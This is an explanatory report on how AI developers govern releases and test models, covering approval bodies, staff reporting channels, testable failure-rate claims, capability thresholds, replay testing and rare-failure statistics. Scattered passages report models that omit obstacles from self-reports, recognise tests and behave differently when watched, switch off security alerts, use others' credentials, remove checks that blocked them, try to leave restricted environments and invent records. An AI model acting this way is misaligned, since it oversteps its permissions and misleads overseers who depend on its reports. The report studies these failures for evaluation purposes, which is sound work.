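| Anthropic | Specialists inside the company | Staff and outsiders comment, but no body makes a formal recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the Board and Trust if the case rests largely on competitors' risks | The Board, through its authority over the chief executive | The Board and Trust in ordinary cases; at least 200 employees |
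| Google | Not specified in public | AGI Futures Council, on long-term questions only | Launch Review forum for models; separate reviews for applications | Not specified in public | Not specified in public |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | The same staff | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The board, through its general oversight | Not specified in public |
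| Meta | Research and product teams | Those teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified in public | Not specified in public |

At every company where it is publicly known who approves a release, managers ordinarily decide. This is unsurprising, since someone has to weigh a release against the company's other plans. The companies differ more in whether anybody outside management learns of a decision early enough to stop it.

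### How staff can report a breach

Employees may know that a company has skipped a test long before its directors do. Any OpenAI employee can report a possible breach of the *Preparedness Framework* under the company's policy on raising concerns. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports and to correct confirmed breaches. Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft lets employees report concerns anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation.

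Anthropic has published more detailed rules:

- Staff can report possible breaches anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer.
- If a report concerns the officer, at least one of the recipients must be a member of the board.
- The Board receives an update every quarter on all reports, including those the company could not confirm. It hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk.
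- Anthropic promises to protect people who report from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that it had added a way, the month before, for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is useful because an employee often sees only part of what happened. For example, a tester who finds that the released version differs from the tested one may not know whether someone else approved the change.

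These channels deal with breaches of policy, so they leave out many bad decisions that policy allows. For example, OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive release a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. An employee who thought such a release reckless would have a safety concern but no breach to report. A company can cover these cases by also accepting reports about decisions that followed the rules, and by sending those reports to someone who took no part in the decision.

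### When a written power is evidence of a used one

Even if a company gives someone written authority over releases, colleagues may not bring decisions to that person, and the person may not refuse a release when refusing would be expensive.

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of their shared technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 New York Times article by Kevin Roose that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, but later confirmed that the tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

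Microsoft ran a small test without the safety board's approval. Nobody had overruled the board, and Microsoft may have gone ahead because the people running the test did not think of it as a release. OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the missing approval by chance. In a 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, Keach Hagey described how an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a long board meeting and mentioned it.

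The case suggests that technical controls are better evidence than a written rule. If the software that puts a model into service will not start without a code from the approving body, a product team cannot skip approval by accident. Someone could still get around the control, but only deliberately, and doing so would probably leave a record.

Past use of the power to delay a release is better evidence still, but it needs context. Kolter's two formal delays would be stronger evidence of independence if his committee had considered six models than if it had considered 60. It would also help to know how long the delays lasted and whether OpenAI changed the models in the meantime. A three-day delay to find a missing document shows less independence than a month-long delay during which a competitor releases its own model.

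A body that has never refused a release may still be effective, because engineers who expect difficult questions may finish their tests properly and withdraw weak proposals before anyone votes. But a body that approves everything without reading it would have the same record. To tell the two apart, a reader can look for smaller effects, such as conditions attached to an approval or differences between the version a team submitted and the one it released.

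The example company can collect this evidence with little effort. For each release, its approving body should record when the complete evidence arrived, what members asked, what they decided and what changed as a result. Suppose that in one year the body approved 12 releases, four of them with conditions, and refused none. If members typically had ten working days with the evidence, the body is probably doing its job. If the evidence usually arrived the afternoon before launch, the auditor should ask whether members had time to read it.

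## Writing down what the model must withstand

The example company's approving body needs a written requirement to compare the evidence with. "The agent is robust" is too vague, because no test result could contradict it. If testers find that the agent refunds a whole booking when a passenger cancels one flight, its builders can reply that they only meant it was robust to spelling mistakes.

### The parts of a testable claim

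A claim that a test can refute has six parts:

- the setting of use, meaning who uses the agent, for which tasks, and whether anyone checks its actions;
- the range of conditions in which the claim holds;
- a definition of failure clear enough that two testers reading the same conversation would agree;
- a tolerated rate, with its unit, such as failures per conversation or per attacker;
- a confidence level (at 95 percent, an agent whose true failure rate exceeds the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing);
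- an owner, whose job is to repair the agent or withdraw the claim if a test refutes it.

The range of conditions is the easiest part to leave incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some staff use a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. A customer-service agent may likewise handle a customer's third message well and the fortieth badly, so the range of conditions should include conversation length.

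### Three claims for the example company

| | Changed conditions | Consistency | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Refunds and booking changes in English, with no employee checking | The same | The same; the attacker has an ordinary customer account |
| Conditions | Up to one tool call in ten times out; unfamiliar date formats; reworded requests; up to six passengers, four flights and 40 messages | The same request, customer data and version, run ten times | Up to 50 conversations per attacker, who knows the public rules and may use another AI model or hide instructions in uploaded files |
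| Failure | Any serious failure on the company's list | The ten runs do not all end in the same refund, booking change or transfer to staff | At least one serious failure that the attacker set out to cause |
| Tolerated rate | 1 in 10,000 conversations | 2 in 100 requests | 5 in 100 attackers |
| Confidence | 95 percent | 95 percent | 95 percent, for the listed kinds of attack only |
| Owner | Head of delivery | Head of research | Head of engineering |

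The central test group owns none of these claims, because its job is to try to refute them.

The company's limit of one serious failure per 100,000 conversations allows about 100 a month, and the failures allowed under all the claims must fit within that total. Suppose 5 percent of the 10 million monthly conversations, or 500,000, involve one of the changed conditions. At the rate tolerated for those conditions, one in 10,000, they would produce 50 serious failures. If 400 attackers use all their attempts and 5 percent of the attackers succeed once, that adds 20. Only 30 failures remain for the other 9.48 million conversations, so their limit has to be about one in 316,000, roughly three times as strict as the overall target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because an attacker who finds a trick that works will probably use it again.

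The choice of unit matters most in the claim about attacks. If the company promised that 99 percent of attack conversations would fail, someone who tried 50 times would still have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming independent attempts. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the agent would have to resist about 999 in 1,000 attempts.

The consistency claim is also stricter than it looks. If each run had a 1 percent chance of ending differently from the usual result, about 10 percent of requests would vary within ten runs, and the agent would fail. But an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time would still pass, so the company also needs a requirement for correct answers.

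### What laws and standards leave to the company

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Their systems should be resilient to errors and faults, and they need protection against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. According to aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the technical documentation must also describe the accuracy metrics. But Article 15 sets no acceptable failure rate, so providers cannot tell from it whether one wrong decision in 1,000 is too many.

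These duties do not apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first group includes systems for employment, education and credit assessment. Its original date was August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed it, according to the National Law Review. A refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, but it could count as a credit assessment system if a retailer let it decide who may pay in instalments.

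European standards should eventually supply some of the missing detail. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them, and that providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), gives background on existing methods. Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove a property for every input in a defined range. For example, an engineer might prove that a small image classifier gives the same answer whenever a picture's brightness changes by less than 2 percent. Such a proof is much harder for a service agent, because nobody can define every way a customer might ask for a refund.

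Part 3 covers statistical methods, which suit the example company's claims better because they estimate failure rates from samples. ISO (2025) circulated a draft for comment in December 2025, and by mid-2026 ISO listed the final draft as awaiting approval. All three parts concern methods, so a company that follows them still has to choose the failure rate it will tolerate.

The US standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It divides risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. It calls for testing in conditions similar to actual use, which corresponds to the setting in a claim, and for recording where the results may not apply, which corresponds to the claim's range of conditions. The framework deliberately lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so a company could follow it carefully and still release an agent that fails ten times as often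 as a competitor's.

### Capability thresholds

The example company's claims concern an agent's mistakes. When makers of the most capable models decide what their safeguards must withstand, they also consider how much harm a model could help someone cause. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe, a much lower threshold than in the older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers in every category except manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. In cybersecurity, tiers 2 and 3 closely match the older framework's High and Critical thresholds,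 which are the ones used in the last column here.

| Tier | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or practical help with known methods of attack | No additional safeguards under the older framework |
| 2 (High) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
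| 3 (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development too; development halts until OpenAI has specified what they must be |

To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's staff first run automated tests with score levels that they set in advance. Experts may then investigate further, and the final judgement takes all the evidence into account. Because a user with better tools may get more out of the model than the testers did, OpenAI treats one round of tests as showing the least a model can do. When it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it and applied stronger safeguards. But OpenAI describes this as past practice, which is weaker than a promise to do it every time.

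OpenAI applied this rule to its model Astra in August 2026. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It tightened security, extended monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

The Critical threshold was supposed to halt development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, but some of Astra's training and testing went ahead under the new controls. This complied with the rule only if those controls counted as the specified safeguards, and OpenAI was still defining them during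 the same weeks. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because OpenAI had not written down beforehand which safeguards would be adequate.

The requirements for safeguards are also vague. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, but sets no minimum. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objects that the framework gives no level of assurance, which this report calls a confidence level, and so is not much of a commitment.

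### Fixed thresholds or reasoned argument

Anthropic used to define AI Safety Levels, each listing the safeguards a model needed once its abilities reached a certain point. It also implied that it would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. On February 24, 2026, it dropped the fixed lists for future models. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model will not lead to catastrophe. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological weapons, for instance, developers have to show that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic kept its existing protections for such models, including filters at least as robust as its first ones.

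Anthropic gives two main reasons. First, it cannot yet say in detail which tests will reveal a dangerous ability or which safeguards will work, and it found lists for future models "overly rigid". Second, it argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI adds a third reason, that fixed levels gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that it had crossed one, because doing so could require expensive safeguards or a pause.

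The change had started in October 2024, when Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It had also found that a three-month testing schedule led staff to prioritise frequent tests over better ones.

thezvi objects that the levels were useful precisely because they tied Anthropic's hands. The company had to do what it had promised, even if that became expensive, or admit that it hadn't. A company that badly wants to release a model can always find an argument that convinces itself. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

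GovAI points out that Anthropic's old promise was never absolute, because an escape clause let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Even so, GovAI thinks dropping the promise makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report that admits to high risk will attract less attention than a broken pledge to pause.

The critics are right about who should judge the argument, but Anthropic is right that nobody can write a good list of safeguards for abilities not yet measured. The two approaches can be combined. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument can rest on claims with fixed failure rates, so that a failed test removes one of those claims. OpenAI is moving in this direction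 too. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Other proposals still rely on thresholds. On April 17, 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added a new kind of capability level to its framework in certain domains. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass shared limits, according to InfoCom (2026). They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

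### Changing a requirement after the results

Suppose tests of the example company's agent find one serious failure per 7,000 conversations under changed conditions, when the limit is one per 10,000. Most of the failures involve journeys with several flights. The head of delivery proposes removing these journeys from the claim, which would let the agent pass. The new claim describes a safer product if the company also blocks the agent from handling these journeys. But if the company changes only the wording, passengers will encounter the same fault, and the approving body will have lost the evidence that should have stopped the release.

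Rewriting a claim after seeing the test results also undermines its confidence level. An agent that should fail has at most a 5 percent chance of passing one test at 95 percent confidence. If managers could choose among ten versions of the claim, and the results were independent, the chance that the agent would pass at least one could reach 40 percent.

Honest clarifications can cause a similar problem. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and it revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. In July, it decided that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. The reasoning is defensible, and Anthropic published the change. But before July, someone could have concluded from the same evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework raises the same difficulty,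 because its models are already approaching or crossing the existing thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

A requirement that nobody can change has drawbacks too. If a new attack appears the week before launch and the claim does not cover it, the agent could pass even though everyone reviewing it knows it is unsafe. A mistake in the claim could also hold up a sound release for weeks. If staff know that a bad result will automatically stop their work, they have a reason to avoid looking for one.

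The example company should therefore fix each claim before testing starts, but let the test group add conditions or lower the tolerated rate at any time. Changes that loosen a claim should wait for the next release, in line with the rule in the steering committee's charter that no change applies to a release already in testing. If a claim contains a plain mistake, the approving body can still accept the release in writing, but it should see the results under the original and corrected wording side by side.

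## Testing in ordinary use and under changed conditions

Once the example company has finalised its claims, the central test group has 15 working days to try to refute them. It can compare the new version with the old one, reword test questions, repeat runs, use data from new customers or later dates, set long tasks and replay real conversations. Tests with a deliberate attacker are a separate job, which the next section covers. Each of these methods misses some failures, and even if the group uses them all, it needs to run a very large number of tests to establish that serious failures are rare.

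### Comparing the new version with the old one

The easiest test is to give the old and new versions the same tasks and look for regressions, tasks that the old version completed and the new one fails. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes results of this kind from OpenAI's system card. The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they more often left known obstacles out of reports on their own work. They were also easier to persuade to break their rules, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

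Comparing a new version with an old one cannot reveal a fault that both share. If the old agent already refunded whole bookings when a passenger cancelled one flight, the new agent can do the same and get the same score. thezvi adds that tests become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score may mean the developer is falling behind.

Small differences in scores are often due to chance. Suppose the new version completes 92 percent of 500 tasks and the old one completed 90 percent. The 95 percent error bar on a score *p* from *n* independent tasks is roughly ±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the old version, that is ±2.6 percentage points. If the two versions had been tested on different sets of 500 tasks, the error bar on the two-point difference would be ±3.5 points, and the new version could easily be worse.

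Testing both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect it. If the new version completes 20 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 10 that the old one completed, the difference is still two points but its error bar shrinks to 2.1 points, which is still too large to rule out chance. Someone should read the 10 newly failed tasks in case they all concern one airline's rules.

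### Rewording the questions and repeating them

Altered copies of a question show whether a model understood the request or could only handle one wording of it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) uses a language model to write many new versions of each question, removes near-duplicates and keeps only the versions that other models judge to have the same meaning. It classes a question as reliable for a given model if the model answers every wording correctly, brittle if it answers only some correctly, and absent if it answers none correctly.

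Clearer instructions may help when an agent answers a question correctly in some wordings but not others, while a question it fails in every wording probably needs retraining or a transfer to human staff. When a model writes the new wordings, they tend to be tidier than messages from real customers, who send half a sentence with a typo and a second request attached. Two requests can also be wrongly judged equivalent. For example, "cancel my flight" and "cancel my booking" look the same, but if the booking has three flights, an agent is right to treat them differently.

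Repeating an unchanged request catches an agent that succeeds only some of the time, but not one that makes the same mistake every time.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google repeatedly tested 18 models on 544 easy text and picture questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, they averaged 85.8 percent, with individual scores from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

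Part of this drop is expected, because a model with a 97 percent chance of success on each try gets four independent tries right only about 89 percent of the time. Other models dropped much further. One got at least one answer right in nearly every group but was consistent in only 18.6 percent of them. A user who tried that model once or twice could form a very good impression of it.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. A retailer whose agent judges photographs of damaged shoes should therefore test the agent separately on pictures.

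These scores do not show how often models fail at everyday questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that it would be surprising for a model to get wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong. It notes that leading models improved significantly on the test within six months, so the company should look up current results before relying on these scores.

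### New customers, later dates and longer tasks

If testers draw conversations at random from all 200 of the example company's customers, they learn how well the agent does for those 200. To learn how well it would do for a new customer, they have to keep some customers, perhaps 20, out of development altogether and test on those. They can also hold out a later period, building the agent on conversations up to September and testing it on October's. This catches faults with new products and changed habits, but misses faults that appear only at other times of year, such as in handling returns of Christmas presents.

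Test results can change over time even if nobody changes the model. In late October 2026, the disinformation watchdog NewsGuard found that three AI tools repeated a false allegation against a Texas Senate candidate. According to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, the tools cited professional fact-checkers when AFP tried them later, after the claim had been widely debunked. The web pages they drew on had changed. Testers should record the date of every run and what the agent could look up at the time.

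Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. If each message carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure, a conversation with three messages fails about 3 times in 10,000, and one with 40 messages fails about 40 times in 10,000. The actual rate may be lower if the agent notices its mistakes, or higher if it builds on them. OpenAI says the persistence that makes its long-running models useful also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions.

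A customer can also lead a model to break a rule over several messages without meaning any harm. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), journalists asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, so a test that stopped after one message would have recorded only refusals. After two or three messages, in which the journalists mentioned being in a hurry, four listed candidates to match the supposed voter's politics.

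A 40-message test can cost as much as ten short ones, so companies tend to run few long tests. They may therefore have the least evidence about long conversations, where a model has the most opportunities to make mistakes.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid inventing customers by giving a new model the conversations that people had with the old one. OpenAI described its version of this method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and the accompanying paper is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

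1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count the known kinds with grading programs. Their share of the replies is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

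The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models released between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts after its release but before looking at the results.

Replay was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent). OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13 (54 percent). With the other kinds of misbehaviour included, replay was right 84 percent of the time.

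Replay was less accurate at forecasting the rates themselves. Its forecasts followed the real rates closely overall, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and were usually within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4 they were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Replay came closer than that assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds, and on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently, which is also when a company most needs a warning.

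The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, a factor of 21. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given 11. An error that large would be a serious problem for the example company, because an agent forecast to fail at half the permitted rate could actually fail at about ten times that limit.

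The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed the main suspected cause, a difference in how the two systems generated replies. Changes in what users ask are harder to fix. In the older deployments, misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Recent conversations are therefore probably a better basis for replay than a long history.

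Replay is hardest for agents, because a new model may call a tool that the old one never used, and a test should not let it take real actions such as issuing refunds. In a further experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judging model that saw a real and an imitated session side by side mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6 percent.

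*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) applies simulation to customer-service agents. Its developers could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and they caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading them. Tools that make changes returned invented responses, so the simulation did not test delays, lasting changes to accounts or the behaviour of the systems behind the tools. If slow payment software led the example company's agent to try again and pay a refund twice, a simulation like this would miss the error, but a full copy of the payment software with pretend money could catch it.

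Outsiders rarely have access to a company's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts from the public data are still accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common.

### When a model recognises the test

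A model may behave differently with customers than in conversations it treats as possible tests. Williams and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-5.2 was treating conversations as possible tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model directly whether a conversation was a test, searched the model's own reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and looked for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone grades or oversees the work.

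| Sign | Ordinary tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In simulated use, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The figures near 100 percent show how recognisable ordinary tests are to a model asked to look for them. The model under test did not necessarily suspect something every time. Often the format revealed the test, as with an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution".

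Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In a study from November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models on a test of respecting warnings with similar situations in real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test than in the real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The results depended on how a model interpreted the test. Models respected the warning in 61.3 percent of the runs where they identified the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8 percent of those where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but the result is a good reason not to assume that test scores always overstate how well a model behaves in real use.

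Such a test can still help in choosing between versions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions that models that scored better on the test tended to do better in real use. The example company could therefore trust the test's ranking of two versions more than the failure rate it gives for either.

The problem of models recognising tests is likely to get worse. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during some of the training that makes its models more capable, and its system card reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi adds that the earlier model already recognised tests without mentioning it, so a lack of suspicion in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. Testers can at least remove obvious clues that a current model would notice, such as a customer called "Test User 4" with order number 12345.

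### How many clean tests are enough

Even when tests are realistic, testers need many of them. If an agent fails seriously in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After *n* tests without a serious failure, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The table applies this to the example company's requirements.

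| Requirement | Highest tolerated rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| Changed conditions | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Ordinary conversations, after allowing for changed conditions and attacks | 1 in 316,000 | About 950,000 |
| Consistency | 2 in 100 requests | About 150 requests, each run ten times |

If the model fails once, the first figure rises from 300,000 to about 474,000 tests, and if it fails twice, to about 630,000. The company has to choose the number of tests, and how many failures it will accept, before it starts. If testers keep adding tests until the result looks good, they no longer have 95 percent confidence.

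A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true rate is one serious failure per 200,000 conversations, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300,000 without one. An agent with one failure per million has a 74 percent chance. With a million tests, the company could accept up to four failures, which would raise the first agent's chance of passing to 44 percent and the second's to over 99 percent. An agent only slightly better than the requirement is therefore very expensive to approve, and it may be cheaper to improve the agent than to keep testing it.

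Reading 300,000 conversations at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, so a grading program has to review most of them. If the program misses one serious failure in five, the company needs 375,000 tests with no detected failure instead of 300,000. If it wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, staff have about 300 to read, which takes ten hours. The company can measure the share of missed failures by adding known failures to the conversations and counting how many the program misses.

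Failures that nobody has thought of are harder to rule out. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then rule out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000. For a known failure that the graders always recognise, the same number of conversations without that failure would rule out rates above about one in 233,000.

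### Why related tests count for less

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent, but altered copies of the same request are not. Suppose the example company reaches 300,000 tests by writing 30,000 requests and rewording each one ten ways. If the agent always treats all ten wordings alike, the company has effectively run 30,000 tests and can claim only a failure rate below one in 10,000.

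The ten results are usually similar but not identical. Statisticians then divide the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300,000 tests count as about 54,500 independent ones and the limit is roughly one in 18,000. This is only a rough guide when failures are very rare, because testers have too few failures to estimate the correlation.

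Error bars widen for the same reason. If 500 test tasks came from 50 bookings, ten from each, with the same correlation, the error bar on a score of 90 percent would grow from 2.6 to 6.2 points. A simple way to account for this is to average the scores within each booking, then calculate the error bar from the spread of those 50 averages.

Differences between customers can matter more than differences in wording. A hundred thousand conversations with one airline all test the same set of refund rules. If testers examine 20 randomly chosen customers and find no faulty rules, as many as 14 percent of all customers could still have some, no matter how many conversations the testers replayed for each.

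### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would happen about once a month at the example company. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of showing it. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the conversations in which failure is likely, then correcting for that choice.

Suppose 1 percent of the company's conversations concern refunds for journeys with several flights. A random sample of 300,000 would include about 3,000 of them. The testers could instead run 30,000 conversations about these refunds. If they find 30 serious failures, the rate for this kind of refund is one in 1,000. Since these refunds are 1 percent of the total, they add one serious failure per 100,000 conversations overall, which is the company's entire limit. If their share doubles in the summer holidays, they add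 two per 100,000.

This method estimates known risks well, but it provides no evidence about the other 99 percent of conversations, which still need their own clean tests.

Testers can also use a smaller sample to forecast failures across many more requests. For each request, they estimate the chance of failure, either from many runs or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. Suppose the worst of 100 requests fails once in 10,000 runs, the worst of 1,000 fails once in 1,000, and the worst of 10,000 fails once in 100. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 requests will fail once in ten runs. The company can then anticipate requests that fail often before it finds any. But the forecast assumes that unseen requests resemble the tested ones, so it would not account for a wrong refund rule that a delivery engineer writes for a new customer next month.

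OpenAI also devotes resources to searching for rare failures. Its *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, combines three kinds of evidence, including fixed tests and observation. Fixed tests track known problems from one model to the next. Observation during training and real use, including use by OpenAI's own staff, can reveal problems that nobody wrote a test for. In one case, an agent told not to send Slack messages had also switched off security alerts. But with observation, a rare failure may take a long time to appear, monitors may miss it, and safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next.

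The third kind of evidence comes from auditor agents, which get a lot of computing power to try to make a model misbehave. They change the task or its surroundings, watch the response and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI says these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and writes a new test for it.

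An audit can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because the auditor chose the circumstances. Someone then has to find out how often those circumstances occur. For example, an auditor might discover that the agent reveals the wrong passenger's address when two people on a booking have the same surname. The example company could count such bookings in its records, test the agent on a few thousand of them and work out the overall failure rate, as it did for journeys with several flights.

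### Testing the product that customers use

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR reports that 13.9 percent of the chatbots' October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9 percent contained errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. All these figures apply only to the versions that the researchers tested.

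Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar. That is a good answer if the comparison was large enough. With 100 questions through each route, error rates of 33 and 25 percent could differ by chance alone.

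Meta made a similar objection in early 2024, when a study found false election information in answers from its Llama 2 model. The company told CBS News that Llama 2 was a model for developers (*AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*). When Meta put the same questions to its public product, most of the answers directed users to state election authorities.

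Even when such objections are correct, they do little to reassure a business that builds on the API. If the example company bought its model through the API, it could not count on the safeguards in the supplier's chat application and would have to add and test its own. A good result on the supplier's website would be weak evidence of how the company's own agent would perform.

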